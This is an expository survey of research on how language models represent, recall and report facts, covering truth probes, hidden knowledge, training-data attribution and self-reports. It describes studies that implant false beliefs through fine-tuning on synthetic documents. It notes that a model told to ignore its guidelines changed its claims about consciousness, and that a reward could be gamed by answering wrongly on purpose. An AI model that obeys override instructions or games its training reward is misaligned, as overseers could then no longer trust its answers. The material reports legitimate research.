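Probes trained only to distinguish "true" from "false" often classified these invented cases confidently as one or the other, even with an added procedure for indicating uncertainty. They also transferred poorly to new subjects. The three-way probe did better in both respects. Asking the models directly wasn't a good substitute for probing, because they tended to overuse one answer.

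Truth and falsehood also lay along nearly independent directions, not at opposite ends of a single line. The two probes used 1.93 independent directions, by a measure that would be 1 if they lay on one line and 2 if they were fully independent.

To test whether a model uses the direction a probe finds, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activations along that direction just before the word that completed a statement. They then compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. Shifting along their own probe's direction favoured the correct word by a standardised 0.44, compared with 0.16 for Marks and Tegmark's method. An existing probe with a separate direction for negation reached 0.41 but generalised badly, so a direction can influence a model's output without being a general representation of truth.

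The invented names leave some doubt about the third category. "Staakess" looks odd, unlike an ordinary name such as "Ada Lindqvist", so the probe may partly have learned to detect strange words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that such names may not capture how models represent what they don't know. Even so, the three-way probe suggests a better way to test fine-tuning on new facts, by checking whether a claim moves from "neither" to "true".

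### What probes find after training implants a claim

The false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted also held up to varying degrees in behavioural tests. The researchers used two kinds of probe, one much stricter than the other, to see how the models represented the claims internally.

The standard probe was trained on 200 statements about what category a thing belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company. It was fitted to layer 35 of each altered Llama 3.3 70B model, then applied to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claim. A claim passed if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

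All but the most egregious claims mostly passed the probe test. Training on documents had made the model represent the new answer as true and the old one as false, which is more than it needs to repeat a sentence. But the claims also mostly passed when they appeared only in a persuasive prompt, and prompted models usually stopped affirming a claim after a warning that it might be false. A pass therefore doesn't show that a belief will last. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning before applying the probe, scores fell more for the prompted models than for the fine-tuned ones, so the probe did detect the difference when the claim was challenged.

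In the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether any linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more subjects about which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The training data always included other implanted falsehoods, so the probe could learn what made them different.

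The probe identified most of the false claims as false, including subtle technical ones, such as the one about Roman concrete, and egregious ones, such as inverse cube gravity. But it could not distinguish genuine knowledge from any of the claims about events after the model's training data ended, or from three of the five about earlier events.

The three falsehoods about earlier events are the better evidence, because many of the others were already plausible to the original model. But there are only three, and the result depended somewhat on how the probe was trained. When Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true claims out of its training, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events, and only two still passed to a substantial degree. Without those true claims, the probe could also use traces that synthetic documents leave whether or not a claim is true.

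#### What follows from passing or failing

A model may believe a claim even if a probe can distinguish it. Slocum and colleagues broke the strict probe's direction down into interpretable features. Some concerned false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected, but others concerned hypothetical scenarios or how normal something seemed. The probe may therefore have detected the surprised tone of the synthetic documents. People can also tell their surprising beliefs from their ordinary ones while holding both.

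Passing the strict test also doesn't show that the model represents a claim exactly as it does a known truth. The test looked only for a linear difference at one layer, and linear probes can miss much of the information in a model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final multiple-choice answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from its activations. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, while a probe that could give tokens different weights was right 88% of the time. The second probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels, so it was reading information from the model rather than computing the answers itself.

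Within those limits, a probe can provide evidence about a fine-tuned claim that the model's answers alone can't. If the probe's reading for the Lindqvist claim rises in wordings and formats that training never used, the model has probably gone beyond the simplest form of surface learning, which is memorizing a string of words. The evidence is stronger if altering the internal state that the probe reads also changes what the model does in related tasks.

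A high probe reading is evidence that the model believes a claim, at least on a fairly undemanding account of belief. Most philosophers require belief for knowledge, but they also require truth and justification, and the reading is not evidence of either. Some falsehoods passed even the strict test, and a reading can be high whether or not anyone checked the building records. It also doesn't show whether the model gave more weight to an archivist than to a hoaxer, so probe readings can't show that the model has acquired knowledge.

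### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

Probes can also find information that is missing from a model's answers, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model had no way to distinguish true from false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separated clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94% accuracy, using the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. The distinction was harder to read in later layers.

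Recognising that a statement is false is easier than knowing the right answer, though. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a test closer to knowledge of a particular fact. They gather many possible answers to a question and score each one. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which a right answer scores higher than a wrong one:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

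The scores can come from the model's outputs, using the probability that it generates an answer or the probability that it calls the answer true when asked. They can also come from a probe on its activations. If the probe gives a higher K than any of the output-based methods, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

In one example, researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The researchers compared each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, and its judgments when asked whether each answer was true did so in five. The probe's scores did so in all eight. But the probe scored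 "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465, so a researcher who counted anything below 0.5 as disbelief would have concluded that Gemma rejected a right answer.

Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's K averaged 40% higher in relative terms than the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. The questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. The researchers trained the probe on different facts from those in the test, so it could not have learned the test answers in training.

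For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 random attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison is imperfect because people in that state often find the word eventually.

Using the probe to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised average accuracy from 21% to only 24%. Accuracy reached 32% when the researchers made sure the right answer was among the candidates. Much of the model's hidden knowledge therefore improved accuracy only when the right answer was supplied.

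A wrong answer after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned nothing. A model that names Erik Holm might still encode the link between Lindqvist and the lighthouse. But a fact that the model can't use to answer any question isn't usable knowledge, even if a probe can detect it clearly. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether the models could draw inferences from hidden facts, and they studied only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

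### Whether a model can report what it knows

Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that the simpler method of asking a model what it knows would work, because a model can answer plausibly without drawing on any internal record. Researchers can test whether a model can learn to do better.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The model therefore couldn't see its answer to the trivia question when it said whether it knew.

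Simple agreement between the two would be misleading. A model that gets 90% of the questions right can agree with itself 90% of the time by always saying yes. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of right answers for which the model says it knows, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers for which it says so. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A score of 0 means the reports do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a score of about 1 is moderate. The hit and false alarm rates below are calculated from other rates that Park and colleagues published.

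| Model | Said it knew when right | Said it knew when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of the trivia questions correctly, but for nearly all the questions it got wrong, it also generated a claim to know the answer. Newer models have since replaced all three commercial models.

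To train the smaller models, Park and colleagues made many copies with small random changes to their weights, scored each copy on both questions, and moved the original toward the copies that did best. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another if its claim to know or not know matched whether the answer was correct. Without the point for correctness, a model could have succeeded by deliberately answering wrongly and saying it didn't know.

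All five small models improved, and the improvement carried over to other datasets and languages. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on the trivia questions also rose from 36% to 51%, so the training changed its answers as well as how it reported on itself.

A model could do well here by learning which topics it usually answers correctly. To test for this, Park and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the invented events from *FictionalQA*, then trained it to report its knowledge using only ordinary trivia. It became better at identifying which of its answers about the invented events were right, although it had not been trained to report on them. This is some evidence that a model can learn to monitor what it has learned from fine-tuning.

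Such a report is still only about whether the model has an answer it expects to be right. A model that had thoroughly absorbed a hoax about Holm would probably say it knew who designed the lighthouse.

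## Observations that trace a model's assertions back to human text

When researchers fine-tune a model on claims they chose, they know what caused any change in its answers. But the models people use learned most of what they can state from trillions of tokens of text that people wrote for one another. A few developers publish that text, so researchers can search it for the source of a finished model's answer.

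These observations are closer to how models usually learn from testimony, but they make causes harder to separate. If a model answers questions about famous buildings better than questions about obscure ones, the reason may be that more documents discuss the famous ones, but famous buildings may also have better sources, more distinctive names and easier questions. Pretraining costs too much to repeat many times with different texts, so most of this evidence is correlational.

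### Finding the documents behind an answer

The simplest method is to search for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with all of its training data, roughly 3.2 billion documents. Within seconds, the tool highlights long, distinctive phrases that match word for word. A user who sees a claim about the Space Needle, for example, can open the matching document and often the web page it came from. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The model may have learned the fact from documents that worded it differently, and the matching page may be wrong.

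Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tried to get closer to causes. For each training passage, they calculated the direction in which learning from it would push the model's weights. They then compared this with the direction that would make a particular answer more likely:

influence = g(passage) · g(answer)

Here g is the direction of the push, with some corrections, scaled to length one. The model had 8 billion weights and had trained on 365 million passages of web text. To check the scores, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the answer's probability changed. Training on the highest-scoring passages raised the probability more than two and a half times as much as training on passages from an ordinary keyword search, but the keyword search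 was better at finding passages that stated the fact.

In one example, the model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", but the passage that most influenced its answer was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had probably guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. If so, it hadn't learned from anyone where Shumye died. A test that only counted right answers couldn't distinguish such a guess from knowledge learned from testimony.

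These measurements come from the end of training, when a passage stating a well-learned fact has little further effect on the model. Such passages may have mattered more earlier. The model was also weak, completing only 32% of a large set of factual prompts correctly. As model size and training time increased, the influential passages more often stated the fact.

### How often people mention a fact

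The best-known finding of this kind links a model's accuracy on a fact to how often the fact appears in its training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

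People did best on questions about rare facts, which counts against the possibility that these questions are simply harder. But unlike the models, people had the relevant text in front of them.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran a causal test. They deleted every document they had counted for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of a web corpus, and trained a model with 4.8 billion weights from scratch on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on the whole corpus on questions that originally had many documents, so the deleted documents were probably responsible for many of the second model's right answers. The test doesn't show how many documents a model needs, because it removed all of them at once. The counts were also rough, since only a third of 300 sampled documents contained enough information to answer the question.

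Later studies have confirmed the pattern and added to it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve that depends on a model's size and how common the topic is in training text. The curve explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy also rises with how often a particular form of a name appears. A model might therefore do better with "the Corran lighthouse" than with "Miss Lindqvist's tower", a rarer name for the same building. *LMEnt* (2025) adds that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns and forgets, and that the point in training when a fact first appears may also matter.

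The usual explanation for errors about rare facts has changed. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models might need a quadrillion weights to answer questions about such facts well. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models had stored most of the rare facts tested but often couldn't recall them. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted the fact as stored if the model could then supply it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. To count as knowing a fact, a model also had to answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. Without written reasoning, the leading models failed this test for about a quarter to a third of the facts.

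Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. The gap in recall was much larger. Without reasoning, the model recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from popular pages but only 63.3% of those from unpopular ones. When models designed for reasoning reasoned in writing, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly.

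"Stored" may be too strong a word, because about a hundred words of the original article can help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Even so, leading models, like the smaller ones that Gekhman and colleagues probed, seem to hold facts that they can't state when asked.

### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

Calderon and colleagues also found that models could pick the answer to a reversed question from a list as easily as the answer to a direct one, even when they were worse at producing the reversed answer themselves. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied when recall and recognition appear in training. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on 150 invented facts, each worded ten ways. After every pass through the data, they asked each model to give the answers and to judge proposed answers,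 some of which were wrong.

The models consistently learned to recognize correct answers before they could recall them. For a time, a model could judge answers much better than chance while almost never producing the right one. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so it did not reveal this gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

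They also tried changing the answer in every training sentence. The models soon gave the new answer when asked, but they accepted both the old and the new one as correct. This isn't a contradiction for some facts, such as the invented cure for a disease, since a disease can have two cures. But accepting both answers would clearly be an error if the question were who designed a lighthouse that had only one designer. A model retrained to credit Erik Holm might name him when asked, yet still agree with a user who credited Ada Lindqvist.

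Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write about some of these much more than others. The models could neither recall nor recognise the least covered results. They could recognise but not reliably recall those with more coverage, and could do both for the best covered. For basketball games in 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88%. The amount of coverage is only an informed guess, and share prices differ from lottery numbers in other ways too.

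The models also had trouble with facts that change every week. When asked whether a song had held a certain place in the American singles chart in a given week, they wrongly accepted the song that held that place the week before or after more often than a random song from the top ten. The researchers see this as a sign of the two-answer problem, but imprecise memory for dates would produce the same mistake.

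Recognition alone isn't usable knowledge, since someone else has to suggest the answer first.

### Repeating what people get wrong

Repetition can also teach a model falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant who could look things up. Replies such as "no comment" counted as truthful. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you can't see anything in it, while the largest replied that you get seven years of bad luck.

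Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that the training text makes likely. A larger model predicts text better, so it should reproduce common errors more faithfully. The researchers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the wording could have caused the errors. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions, which supports the explanation that the errors came from misconceptions in the training text.

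*TruthfulQA* predicted that fine-tuning for something other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than increasing model size alone. This had largely happened by the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Owain Evans's *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* reports that such models were much more truthful than GPT-3 and more truthful than their own base models. Larger models had also become more truthful once developers combined size with fine-tuning for accuracy.

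Evans offers an explanation, parts of which he describes as speculative. When a model answers immediately, it usually draws on answers that people gave in its training text rather than weighing the evidence. It gives more weight to texts that fit the question and resemble sources that led to truthful answers in fine-tuning. By combining many sources, it can be more accurate than most of the writers, just as an average of many forecasts often beats a single forecaster. A model that immediately affirms Fermat's Last Theorem may go on to discuss the proof, but the proof isn't why it gave that answer. When the model reasons in writing first, the reasoning is more likely to determine its answer.

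Most people who know that a theorem is true haven't followed its proof, so imitating good sources doesn't rule out knowledge. But the model's reliability then depends on whether training favoured good sources, and experiments on source sensitivity give only mixed evidence that it did. Combining sources doesn't help when they all copied the same mistake. A model that reasons in writing can catch an error in mathematics because it can check each step. It is much less able to catch an error about who designed a lighthouse if everything it can recall about the building came from the sources that made the mistake.

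### What a model says about itself

If a writer truthfully states that "Lindqvist designed the Corran lighthouse," the sentence is still true when a model repeats it. But "I walked by the river this morning" was true when a diarist wrote it and is false when a model repeats it, because "I" and "this morning" now refer to something else. A person who reads the diary learns that the diarist went for a walk, while a model is trained only to predict the diarist's words, including "I". Similarly, "I don't know who designed the lighthouse" can be true of its author and false of a model that has stored the answer.

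In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced where models' statements about their own minds come from. The study used about 90,000 continuations of set prompts, written by small models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2. It tested the models at 66 points in pretraining, and OLMo 2 again after later stages of training. Šekrst also counted phrases in four bodies of text, and the table gives their occurrences per billion tokens.

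| Phrase | Pythia's pretraining text | Text similar to OLMo 2's pretraining | Fine-tuning dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Preference data consists of pairs of answers, one marked as better, which developers use after the dialogues to adjust the model further.

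OLMo 2 did not learn the standard denial of feelings from the chatbot transcripts in its pretraining text, contrary to Šekrst's expectation. At the end of the main pretraining run, the model was given six possible words to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have". It assigned a probability of 0.96 to "access" and about 0.001 to "feelings". After fine-tuning on the dialogues, the probability of "feelings" rose to 0.25. The pretrained model could already write as a chatbot, but 74% of its first-person claims to be an AI came in response to prompts that began a story about one. Fine-tuning made the model usually write as an AI when it used the first person.

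The finished model's statements about itself depended heavily on the prompt. When asked "Are you conscious?", it denied being conscious in 23 of 25 attempts. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25, with details such as birdsong or a jog in the park. The denials also depended on the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When the prompt asserted that the model had no inner life, the model denied having one 92% of the time with the markers and 49% without them.

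Šekrst argues that a report is evidence about the speaker's inner state only if "I" refers to the speaker and the state helps to produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining is not evidence about today's weather. The training text accounts for the form of the models' denials, and the study found no evidence that the denials depended on any state they described. By Šekrst's standard, a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The denials look like surface learning, since the models have learned how an AI assistant talks about itself but show no sign of reporting on themselves.

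One objection is that people also learn to talk about feelings from others. Šekrst replies that there is separate evidence that people's reports depend on their states, for example that the reports change with the strength of a stimulus. The study doesn't show that models' reports lack such a connection, because even if we know where a sentence got its form, something else may also affect when the model says it. Šekrst concludes only that nobody has shown the connection in these models.

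Another objection is that the models were tiny, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights. Šekrst cites a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted representations of known concepts into the activations of much larger Claude models. Under favourable conditions, the models' reports matched the inserted concept about 20% of the time. So at least some reports by larger models can depend on an internal state, although a concept inserted by a researcher is very different from a feeling.

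It seems right that a model could learn facts about itself through testimony, as people do. Most people know their date of birth only because someone told them. A developer could similarly teach a model to state truthfully which company made it, and no inner state would have to prompt the answer. This doesn't extend to consciousness, because the people who wrote or chose the dialogues couldn't check whether the model had feelings. An archivist who writes about the lighthouse can check the building records, and a model trained on the archive benefits from those checks. Without a comparable way to check for feelings, more careful writers wouldn't have made the model's denials better evidence.
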